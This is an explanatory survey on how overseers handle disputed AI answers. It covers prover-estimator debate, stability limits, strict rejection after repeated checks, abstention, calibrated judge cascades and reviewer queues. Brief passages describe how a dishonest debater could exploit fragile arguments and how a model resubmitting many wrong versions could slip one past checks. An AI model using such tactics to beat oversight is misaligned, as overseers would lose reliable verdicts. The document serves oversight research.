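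An overseer can also request a second derivation when no critic has offered one. If two independent 100-step derivations reach the same conclusion, the chance that one of them is sound is at least 60%, and with five it is about 90%. Agreement is further evidence when mistaken derivations would usually give different answers. These figures are far too high if the derivations share mistakes, as five attempts by the same model probably would. If the task was to write a proof, a second derivation may establish the theorem without repairing the proof under review.

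### Asking for probabilities instead of a refutation

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for training AI systems, no longer requires the critic to find the error. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. Another, the estimator, takes the critic's part, but only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
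2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for it until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

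Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The prover first receives a small reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator gave its answer. After each breakdown, the prover's average gain is

weight × direction × (new probability − earlier probability).

The earlier probability is the one the estimator gave the claim before the breakdown, and the new probability is what its estimates for the subclaims imply. The direction is +1 if the prover's answer was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". At the end, the person's judgement replaces the new probability, counting as 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights grow by a factor of ρ at each stage, so later rewards can outweigh earlier losses.

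An estimator who doubts a well-supported truth loses whether or not its later estimates are consistent with that doubt. Suppose the claim is true, ρ is 4 and the prover breaks the claim down only once. The weights are then 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the comparison and 1 for the human judgement. The estimator gives the claim a 20% chance, and the prover says that this is too low. If the estimator then gives the subclaims high probabilities that imply 90% for the claim, the prover gains 1/4 × 0.7, or 0.175. If the estimator stays consistent by giving the subclaims low probabilities, the prover can choose one that a person will confirm. If the estimate for that subclaim was 30%, the prover earns a further 0.7.

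Suppose the claim is false. The prover breaks it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent if exactly one subclaim is false. The prover can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low, but this gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. When neither side can find the error, the estimator wins, so the prover has the burden of persuasion.

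### The stability assumption

This works for honest provers only if their arguments aren't too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Suppose each subclaim's correct answer is replaced by a wrong one with probability at most ε, where the errors may be correlated in any way. The breakdown into subclaims is "ρ-stable" if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that meets the assumption. Two thirds of the studies on a drug find it effective, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each favourable study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 20%, even if the studies tend to fail together. The claim is therefore stable with ρ = 4.

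The 100-step argument doesn't meet the assumption for any small ρ. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, then each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. A dishonest estimator could exploit this against a sound argument by giving each step a 99% chance of being true and claiming that exactly one is false. It could then deny a true conclusion while being off by only one percentage point on each step.

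An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the definition, which now limits the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. If the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its breakdowns are ρ-stable, the theorem says that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. It also says that for any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to

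(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + a small margin.

This limit holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right on 60% of questions can be limited to about 0.0023 plus the margin. Training for reward should therefore favour a prover that answers correctly.

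The drawback of this default is that a true answer loses if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true from false conclusions when the arguments are unstable. The prover can still win, however, by finding one stable argument for the same answer.

The guarantee also has practical limits. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so the score from one debate doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the method it gives for building one requires the correct answers, so it isn't usable in practice. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation also grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each breakdown. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

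### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let a critic prove the objection that an argument is unstable. The model breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how the subclaims support the conclusion, for example by majority. The critic then calculates ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the model loses at once, without the critic having to find an error. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

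The table shows this measure for four arguments. Its last column gives the smallest chance that one random check finds a false subclaim when the conclusion is false.

| Argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all necessary | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
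| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With 66 papers in favour, ten random checks have about a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion. The mistakes don't have to be independent. If 17 papers rely on the same faulty dataset, each random check still has a 26% chance of landing on one of them, although the reviewer has to be able to recognise the fault. With only 50 papers in favour, the model loses under a limit of 4, even if all 50 are correct.

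This method gives a guarantee for each question, unlike prover-estimator debate. If the model's answer is wrong, each run exposes it with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3) of 99 subclaims each, about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer, whereas a full check would cover 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other debate rules can do much better on the same argument if the overseer learns about its basic claims only by asking a person to judge them one at a time. For the 100-step argument, an overseer who wants to be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound, must have a person check at least 90 steps. To avoid this, the overseer needs a different argument or a way to check steps that doesn't use human judgement, such as Lean.

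A limit on ρ is therefore a reasonable default for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as those about a drug's effect. It would be a poor default for mathematics because nearly every step of a proof is necessary, so a limit of 4 would reject almost all proofs longer than four steps.

### Experiments on obfuscation

Few experiments have studied this problem. Barnes and Christiano published examples from their debates but did not report how often obfuscated arguments succeeded. In the discussion below their write-up, they said they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the hidden errors.

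In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They had small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debate answers to questions about long passages. The training didn't work; in the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage, and the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

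Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what models learn from them in practice. They also list the weakness of the models as a likely cause, and their experiment can't separate the two. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the original protocol it loses whatever the prover gains. They did not build a set of arguments with hidden errors or measure obfuscation, so their result shows that the method is hard to train, but not whether it would stop an obfuscated argument.

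Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had better results with an ordinary critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped weaker AI judges in three of five model pairings, reducing how often they endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. But these critics could point to something definite, such as an input on which a program failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement without checking it. If a critic can say only that there is an error somewhere, the judge has nothing to check.

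## Reject until every serious objection is answered

The strict default accepts an answer only if the model can resolve every serious objection to it. As in the murder trial, the model has the burden of persuasion once the critic makes a specific objection.

The model chose what to claim and how to argue for it, so it can usually supply a missing step more easily than the critic can show that none exists. If it can't defend a claim, it can make a weaker one. Rejecting by default suits proofs especially well, because one real flaw in a necessary step invalidates a proof even if the other steps are correct. A model can also resubmit a rejected answer, but a wrong answer may be hard to withdraw once people have built on it.

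AI checkers' mistakes are another reason for strictness. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested AI models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the models' approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025), Huang, Tang and colleagues found that strong and weak checkers accept correct proofs at almost the same rate and differ mainly in how many wrong ones they catch. They argue that a reported error should therefore count for more than an approval. This argument is weaker for checkers that raise many false alarms, as GPT-5.5 did in the tests by Kong and colleagues.

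### Accepting only after five clean checks

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full proofs. An AI model writes a solution, tries to improve it, and then checks it under separate instructions. The check produces a "bug report" with two kinds of objection. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof, for example by inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a complete argument. After a critical error, the checker skips everything that relies on it and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues.

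An optional review then deletes mistaken objections from the report, and the model revises its solution. If the model disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a solution only if it passes all five final checks, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of three AI models. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they instead wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best. MathArena, which tests AI models on mathematics competitions, ran the system on a competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the underlying model alone.

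These results don't show how much the five checks contributed, because the system also gave the model many chances to revise. Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's error rates. They had the impression that it seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would count as gaps.

A different group, Huang and colleagues, measured how the strict rule affects verdicts. Their "pessimistic verification" rejects a solution if any of several checks finds a flaw. The most efficient version checks the whole solution, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops when it finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of the wrong solutions using up to seven of these checks, compared with about 66% using a single check. The share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

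Majority voting barely helped, because most checks miss a subtle error. If each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of finding an error, there is an 83% chance that at least one finds it, but only a 16% chance that a majority do.

Some of the solutions that the strict rule rejected had been wrongly graded as correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 rejections by GPT-5 of solutions graded correct. Nine of the solutions had critical errors that the original graders had missed, another nine had minor faults, and the objections to the other two were baseless. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. The strict rule therefore discards fewer correct solutions than the benchmark suggests when the checker is strong, but it discards many when the checker is weak.

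### The price of repeated checks

Suppose each check wrongly flags a right answer 10% of the time and misses the error in a wrong answer 40% of the time. If an answer must pass five independent checks, a right answer passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the rule rejects 41% of right answers. A wrong answer passes with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

The table applies these rates to 800 right and 200 wrong answers. A and R are again the losses from over-acceptance and over-rejection. The totals use unrounded counts.

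| Checks, all of which must pass | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Loss if A = R = 1 | Loss if A = 10, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 880 |
| 2 | 152 | 32 | 184 | 472 |
| 3 | 217 | 13 | 230 | 345 |
| 4 | 275 | 5 | 280 | 326 |
| 5 | 328 | 2 | 330 | 348 |

If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, one check is best. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, four checks are best, because a fifth would reject 52 more right answers to stop three more wrong ones. With five checks, 62% of the rejected answers are right.

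Approval does become very informative. *Odds Law* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a series of checks like this one. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so five acceptances raise them from 4:1 to about 231:1.

Five checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because an error that escapes the first is more likely to escape the second. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets the chance of acceptance vary from answer to answer according to a beta distribution, a standard model for a varying probability. Let m be the average chance of passing one check and c the correlation between two checks of the same answer. An answer that has passed j checks then passes the next with probability

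(ms + j)/(s + j), where s = (1 − c)/c.

With m = 0.4 and c = 0.3, a wrong answer has a 40% chance of passing the first check. If it passes, it has a 58% chance of passing the second, and if it passes the first four, it has a 78% chance of passing the fifth. About 9% of wrong answers pass all five checks, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. The correlation also reduces the share of right answers rejected from 41% to 27%, because the same right answers tend to fail several checks. After five acceptances, the odds that an answer is right are only about 32 to 1. If the correlation were 1, five checks would give the same result as one.

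In the example with A = 10, five correlated checks give a loss of 397. Ten give a loss of about 366, which is still worse than three independent checks. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, although *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured 0.53 in a related setting, between a checker's errors on different answers to the same question.

A checker may miss some errors however many times it checks. If a tenth of wrong answers have such errors, at least a tenth of wrong answers will always pass. Han also shows that extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable. This happens when few right answers, but more wrong ones, nearly always pass a check, so later checks mostly remove right answers. His tests used simulated data, but it is sensible to replace some of the repeated checks with a different model, a calculation or another source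 of evidence.

### One fatal defect against general approval

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to research proofs. The system, developed at Google Research, explores several strategies, divides the chosen one into sections, and has AI critics attack each section's draft. Several AI reviewers then read the assembled proof, and the system combines their reports. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, and general statements of approval do not cancel it.

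Reviewers have to state in every report where the defect is. The system can then revise the affected section, or look for a new strategy if the defect undermines the whole approach. After a revision, the reviewers reread the entire proof, because a change to one lemma can break a later step. The process ends when they accept the proof.

Applying the same standard to early ideas would stop the work before it began. Lin and colleagues therefore sort the open problems in a proposed strategy into major and minor. A problem is major if solving it could force a change to the strategy or its central idea, or if nobody can see how to solve it. Major problems send the system back to exploration. A minor problem has a clear route to a solution, so the system may start writing the proof but must assign the problem to a particular section.

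Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30% of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science by itself and 54% as part of Stellar Colosseum. Running the system with two different models and choosing between their proofs raised this to 71%. The system chose by majority, submitting the first model's proof if it was judged correct in at least five of eight critiques and the second's otherwise. A majority rule is reasonable when wrongly rejecting one proof only means submitting another. An AI grader produced all of these scores, and they measure the performance of the whole system, not how many correct proofs the one-defect rule rejected.

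### Theoria, which certifies an answer or declines it

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026, *Theoria*) built a system that answers expert questions in many subjects. One AI component answers the question, and another rewrites the reasoning as a series of small steps. Each step lists what the argument has established so far and gives one reason for the latest change to that list: a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. AI judges check that the reason covers the entire change, which makes hidden assumptions easier to notice.

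In a test on 95 proofs with planted errors, these judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while a judge that assessed each proof as a whole caught 20. Each method caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors.

A judge's objection blocks the answer unless one of two filters clears it. The "pedantry filter" removes complaints about harmless shortcuts. Judges must number every issue separately, and the filter can overrule a rejection only if every issue is pedantic. The "convention lift" adds a missing assumption to the argument if practitioners would make it by default, a published source states it, and adding it fully resolves the objection. This lift could save a proof like the one about Lie groups, where specialists assume linearity without saying so. The certificate records the added assumption, so readers can see what the answer depends on. If neither filter clears the objection, the system makes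 a limited number of repairs and then declines to certify the answer.

Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 questions, and 96 of them (91%) matched the official answers. Saldivar and Slivinski also count the other nine as defensible. But when they put the nine disputes to four AI judges, the panel consistently sided with Theoria in two, sided with the official answer in one, and found six ambiguous.

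The system declined 80 questions, and its original answers to 58 of them were right. If nobody reviews those answers, the system loses 58 right ones to stop 22 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. On another set of 65 science questions, it declined 26 right answers and five wrong ones, for a break-even ratio of 5.2. It certified only seven of 22 organic chemistry questions. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to the difficulty of putting such reasoning into the required format, so a rejection may have more to do with the format than with whether the answer is right.

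A single AI judge with permission to abstain, a much simpler procedure, did nearly as well. It certified 148 of the 185 answers, and 134 of those were right. Compared with Theoria, it accepted 38 more right answers and five more wrong ones. Based on these small numbers, Theoria is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 7.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one, or if people need its step-by-step record.

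### What counts as an answer to an objection

A rule that requires the model to answer objections must define what counts as an answer. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that propose biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings and revise them after criticism. An AI judge divided the criticism into 332 demands and gave the reply to each demand one of four labels. The table applies those labels to replies to the objection that a proof swaps a limit and an integral without justification. The last column shows what should follow under the strict default.

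| Label | What the reply does | Example | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | Gives a reason or evidence, or a stated ground for refusing | Proves that the functions converge uniformly on a bounded interval | Removed if the overseer finds the reason sound |
| Conceded | Withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim | Restricts the theorem to functions that allow the swap | Removed if the revised answer still does the task |
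| Partly addressed | Meets only part of the demand | Proves convergence on one of the two intervals involved | Stands for the other interval |
| Dropped | Does not take up the demand | Corrects a typing error elsewhere | Stands |

The agents conceded 61% of the demands, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%. The judge had instructions to ignore who was right, so a confident but mistaken reason still counts as "answered", and these figures don't measure how many objections the agents settled. The overseer must then judge whether the reason is sound, and if the overseer can't, the strict default is to reject the answer.

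The high rate of concession is also a risk, because a model that concedes too easily may abandon correct claims. Huang and colleagues saw models turn correct solutions into incorrect ones while revising them, although overall accuracy improved. An overseer should let the model refuse a demand if it can explain why, because a rule that rewards only concessions would encourage such errors.

Stellar Colosseum's instructions make it harder to drop an objection. When the system combines several proposed strategies and a claim faces a serious objection, it must reject, weaken or repair the claim, refute the objection with a specific mathematical reason, or carry the objection forward as unresolved. Critics must also meet a standard, because a test program that crashes counts as missing evidence rather than a counterexample.

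### Whether the strict default gives every critic a veto

The main argument against the strict default is that a critic can block an answer with a wrong objection if the overseer can't dismiss it. A few bad critics can then cause most of the false rejections. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs that AI models had written to assess the work of AI agents. Programs that rejected every case they saw, right or wrong, produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. An organisation can find such critics by testing them on answers it knows to be right, and should do so before letting any critic block an answer.

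A critic can also block a correct answer by raising many baseless objections. If the overseer fails to dismiss 3% of such objections, and the outcomes are independent, a critic who raises 30 has a 60% chance of blocking the answer.

Limiting the critic to three objections would cut that chance to 9%. The critic might leave out a real error, but a limit encourages critics to put their strongest objections first. The limit has to cover all critics together, because ten critics with three objections each could still raise 30. Merging duplicates helps, as long as the overseer doesn't merge distinct objections.

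Penalties for failed objections can deter guessing. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for blocking an answer and loses 0.05 points for each dismissed objection. A baseless objection with a 3% chance of success then loses the critic about 0.02 points on average, while one with a 30% chance still gains about 0.27. But the penalty doesn't apply to objections that nobody can settle, so critics may start raising those instead. Requirements like those Nie and colleagues set for their critic would reduce this incentive.

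Severity grades keep trivial objections from blocking an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. These checkers compared final answers, but critics of reasoning raise similar complaints. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI for economic theory, lists mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality among the false objections that a person had to sort out.

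Reviewing the objections can greatly reduce the number of right answers that repeated checks reject. In the earlier example, suppose a reviewer removes 80% of the false flags against right answers and mistakenly removes 5% of the valid flags against wrong ones. Five independent checks then reject about 10% of right answers instead of 41%, while the share of wrong answers that pass rises only from 1.0% to 1.5%. The benefit depends on the reviewer, because one who dismissed every unfamiliar objection as pedantic would in effect restore the lenient default.

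Finally, the overseer can limit the rounds of repair so that the critic and the model can't keep a case open indefinitely. Later rounds may change little anyway. In the biological study, Byun and colleagues compared the final explanations from runs with different numbers of critique rounds, after allowing for the variation between identical runs. Going from no rounds to one made an extra 34.5% of the matched explanations differ, while going from one to five added only 1.3 percentage points. These figures don't measure whether the explanations improved.

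Unlimited repair also weakens the protection against wrong answers. If each wrong version has a 1% chance of passing all the checks, a model that submits 100 wrong versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the chances are independent. With a limit of ten versions, the chance is about 10%.

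## Abstain or pass the case to a better reviewer

A reviewer who can neither accept nor reject a disputed answer may decline to rule on it. People usually call this abstention, but the word covers four actions that affect the answer differently. Suppose an AI model has rewritten a company's payroll program, a critic objects that the new version miscalculates overtime, and the reviewer can't tell whether the critic is right.

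| What the reviewer does | What happens to the rewritten program |
|---|---|
| Gives no verdict | The payroll manager decides whether to use it, without a ruling |
| Drops the case from the data | Nothing, because this only removes the case from accuracy figures or training data |
| Holds the case for more evidence | The company keeps running the old program until the evidence arrives |
| Escalates the case | A payroll specialist rules on it, and the old program usually runs until then |

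A system's description can leave it unclear whether the system abstains or passes the case to a better reviewer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes an AI judge that checks answers to factual questions. If the judge isn't confident from memory, it searches the web and tries again. If it still isn't confident, it abstains and flags the case for human review. According to a footnote, no human reviewed these cases, and the evaluation excluded them. Anyone who copies the design will have to find human reviewers or decide what to do with the flagged cases without them.

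A verdict of "not enough information" is a claim about the evidence and can be wrong, so it differs from an abstention. Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system that can return this verdict and can also abstain when its confidence in the verdict it reached is low, even if that verdict is "not enough information."

### Coverage and the error rate among decided cases

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. Its two measures are coverage, the share of cases decided, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Neither means much alone, since a judge that rules on only one easy case in a hundred may never be wrong.

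Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. If its 800 most confident verdicts contain 96 errors, declining the other 200 cases lowers the error rate from 20% to 12%. If its 500 most confident verdicts contain 25 errors, declining half the cases lowers it to 5%. Plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of cases the judge rules on, gives the risk–coverage curve. As coverage shrinks, the error rate falls steeply if the judge is much less confident when it is wrong, and stays flat if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

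Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. But two curves with the same area can have different error rates at a given coverage, so an overseer who has to decide 90% of cases should compare error rates at 90% coverage.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstention often halved the error rates of the language models they tested on scientific claims. This gain must come when the models answer only a small share of the claims, because dropping only the least confident fifth of verdicts reduced errors much less on SciFact and increased them on PubMedQA.

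The SciFact test also included only claims whose correct label was "not enough information". This follows from the scores of two altered versions of the system. One skipped the evidence check and always answered "not enough information", and it scored 100%. The other had to give a definite answer every time, and it scored 0%. The experiment therefore measured how often the system refrained from supporting or refuting such claims, but couldn't show whether it recognises claims it can decide.

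### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold chosen by guesswork may let through many more errors than the overseer intended. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to set thresholds that guarantees a minimum rate of agreement between an AI judge's verdicts and people's. The paper's judges compare two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and predict which one people would prefer.

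To estimate its confidence, the judge imitates several human annotators. For each one, it is given a few examples of that annotator's choices and estimates the probability that the annotator would prefer text A. Suppose the probabilities for five annotators are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.7, so the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.7. The more the imitated annotators disagree, the closer the confidence is to 0.5.

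A simpler measure of confidence, the probability the judge gives its own verdict, was far too high. When GPT-4 judged a set of chatbot answers, this probability differed from the actual rate of agreement by an average of 22 percentage points. Imitating annotators cut the gap to about 10 points. But the gap was only 11 points when Jung and colleagues assigned the choices in the examples at random, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating real people.

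They set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases for which people's preferences are known. The main experiments used 500.
2. Start with a strict threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it decides.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and keep the last one before the limit exceeds the target.

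Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and the overseer accepts a 10% risk of missing it. If the judge decides 100 calibration cases and disagrees with people on five, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With six disagreements, the threshold fails. If the judge decides fewer than 22 cases, the threshold fails even with no disagreements.

The same method works for a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge only on the cases that earlier judges passed to it and divide the permitted risk of missing the target among the judges. If every judge meets the target on the cases it decides, the cascade as a whole meets it too.

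The table shows results from 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases. The cascade consisted of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Task and target agreement | Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.90 | 90% | 42% |
| Summaries, 90% | Calibrated cascade | 56% | 91% |
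| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.85 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Calibrated cascade | 63% | 91% |

GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions about chatbot answers, but the cascade with five imitated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one imitated annotator, it cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4 and decided 61% of cases.

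The guarantee is an average over the cases the cascade decides, so the error rate can be higher for some kinds of case. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the judges will evaluate later. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of AI models and testing on answers from another. The cascade still met each target in more than 90% of runs, but with a target of 90% agreement it decided only 32% of cases.

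A judge can agree with people and still be wrong. In one example, the judge and all the human annotators preferred an answer that described the inventor Nikola Tesla as a woman to a correct four-word answer. Badshah and colleagues instead guarantee a limit on factual errors. With a permitted error rate of 20%, one of their judges decided about 45% of a set of general-knowledge questions without searching the web. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but they search many pairs for the one that lets the judge decide the most cases, and a pair can meet the error limit by luck. They therefore also report a stricter version that accounts for this search.

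Unresolved objections are harder to calibrate for, because the method requires correct rulings, which nobody has for objections that nobody could settle. An organisation could use disputes that specialists settled later, but these are probably easier than the ones that stayed open, so the guarantee might not hold for unresolved ones.

### Abstaining for reasons other than doubt

A system may abstain on a case that isn't difficult. In the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the Tribunal that used a 9-billion-parameter model in every role abstained on 132 of 300 claims. A single judge using the same model judged 63 of those 132 correctly.

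One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence contained three figures between 8% and 11%, and judges based on three different models said the claim was false, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In one version, the role that audits the evidence agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule then blocked the verdict because the claim did not state which period it covered.

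Judges can also be more literal than the people who wrote the correct labels. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the eight-month sentences but didn't name the men. The 9-billion-parameter judge supported the claim, while the 27-billion-parameter judge answered "not enough information". The larger judge gave that answer for 151 of the 300 claims, and the smaller judge gave it for 93.

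Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the systems only passages written for other claims, so they usually had good reason to decline. The smaller judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one decided 21. The Tribunal decided 38, or 25 when a larger model did the auditing. One version rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a passage about a prank website called React 365.

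Between 63% and 81% of the verdicts in this test were correct, perhaps because some of the passages were relevant or the models had learned the facts in training. Systems that gave fewer verdicts without the proper evidence also tended to give fewer with it, so they differed mainly in how readily they gave a verdict rather than in how well they detected missing evidence.

### Taking the next reviewer's errors into account

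A confidence threshold sends the next reviewer the cases that the overseer is unsure about, whether or not that reviewer would do better. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which an AI system learns when to pass a decision to another decision-maker by considering that decision-maker's errors and biases. They report that this made the whole process more accurate and less biased, even when the other decision-maker was inconsistent or biased.

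Suppose an overseer has two open cases and a specialist has time for one. The overseer is 60% sure of the verdict on a disputed statistical argument, and the specialist gets 55% of such arguments right. The overseer is 80% sure about a piece of code, and the specialist gets 95% of such code right. If the overseer used a confidence threshold to decide which case to pass on, they would send the statistical argument, and the chance of a correct verdict on it would fall from 60% to 55%. Sending the code instead would raise the chance of a correct verdict on it from 80% to 95%.

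The specialist's accuracy can also depend on which cases arrive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a rare class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases to people, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare-class cases.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each that one of these methods had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy classified that type less accurately than people who saw a more balanced set. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and changed some correct answers to fit. A specialist who keeps receiving flawed proofs might similarly start to pass some because an unbroken run of failures seems unlikely. Classifying galaxies is very different from checking proofs, but the result is a reason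 to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases they actually receive.

### A queue with room for a third of the cases

There are often too few reviewers to take every escalated case. Suppose a software team has 180 changes a day with unresolved objections, and its specialists can review 60 of them. Of the 180 changes, 120 are right and 60 are wrong, and they fall into three groups of 60. As before, A is the loss from accepting a wrong change, and R is the loss from rejecting a right one.

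| Type of change | Right | Wrong | A | R | Better verdict without review | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 | Either | 30 |
| Payments | 42 | 18 | 10 | 5 | Accept | 180 |
| Deletion of old records | 48 | 12 | 100 | 1 | Reject | 48 |

Without any review, the team expects to lose 258 a day. If the specialists always rule correctly, the result depends on which 60 changes they receive.

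| Changes sent to the specialists | Loss avoided | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain (reports) | 30 | 228 |
| Those where a mistake could cost most (deletions) | 48 | 210 |
| A random sample | 86 | 172 |
| Those with the largest expected loss (payments) | 180 | 78 |

The reports are the most uncertain, but mistakes about them do little harm. Wrongly accepting a deletion would do great harm, but the team already avoids this by rejecting deletions by default. The payment changes are the best cases to send to the reviewer because the team expects to lose the most by ruling on them itself. A random sample does better here than two of the deliberate choices because a third of it is payment changes, but with other figures it could come last.

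The choice also depends on how many cases the specialists can settle. If they could settle only a quarter of the payment changes, reviewing those would avoid a loss of about 45, and it would be slightly better to send them the deletions.

A small random sample is useful even when it isn't the best use of today's capacity. If the specialists review only payment changes, the team won't notice when the reports become less reliable. The team could send 54 payment changes and six cases drawn at random from the remaining 126. This adds about 13 to the daily loss, but after 20 working days the team will have 120 randomly chosen rulings to check its figures against.

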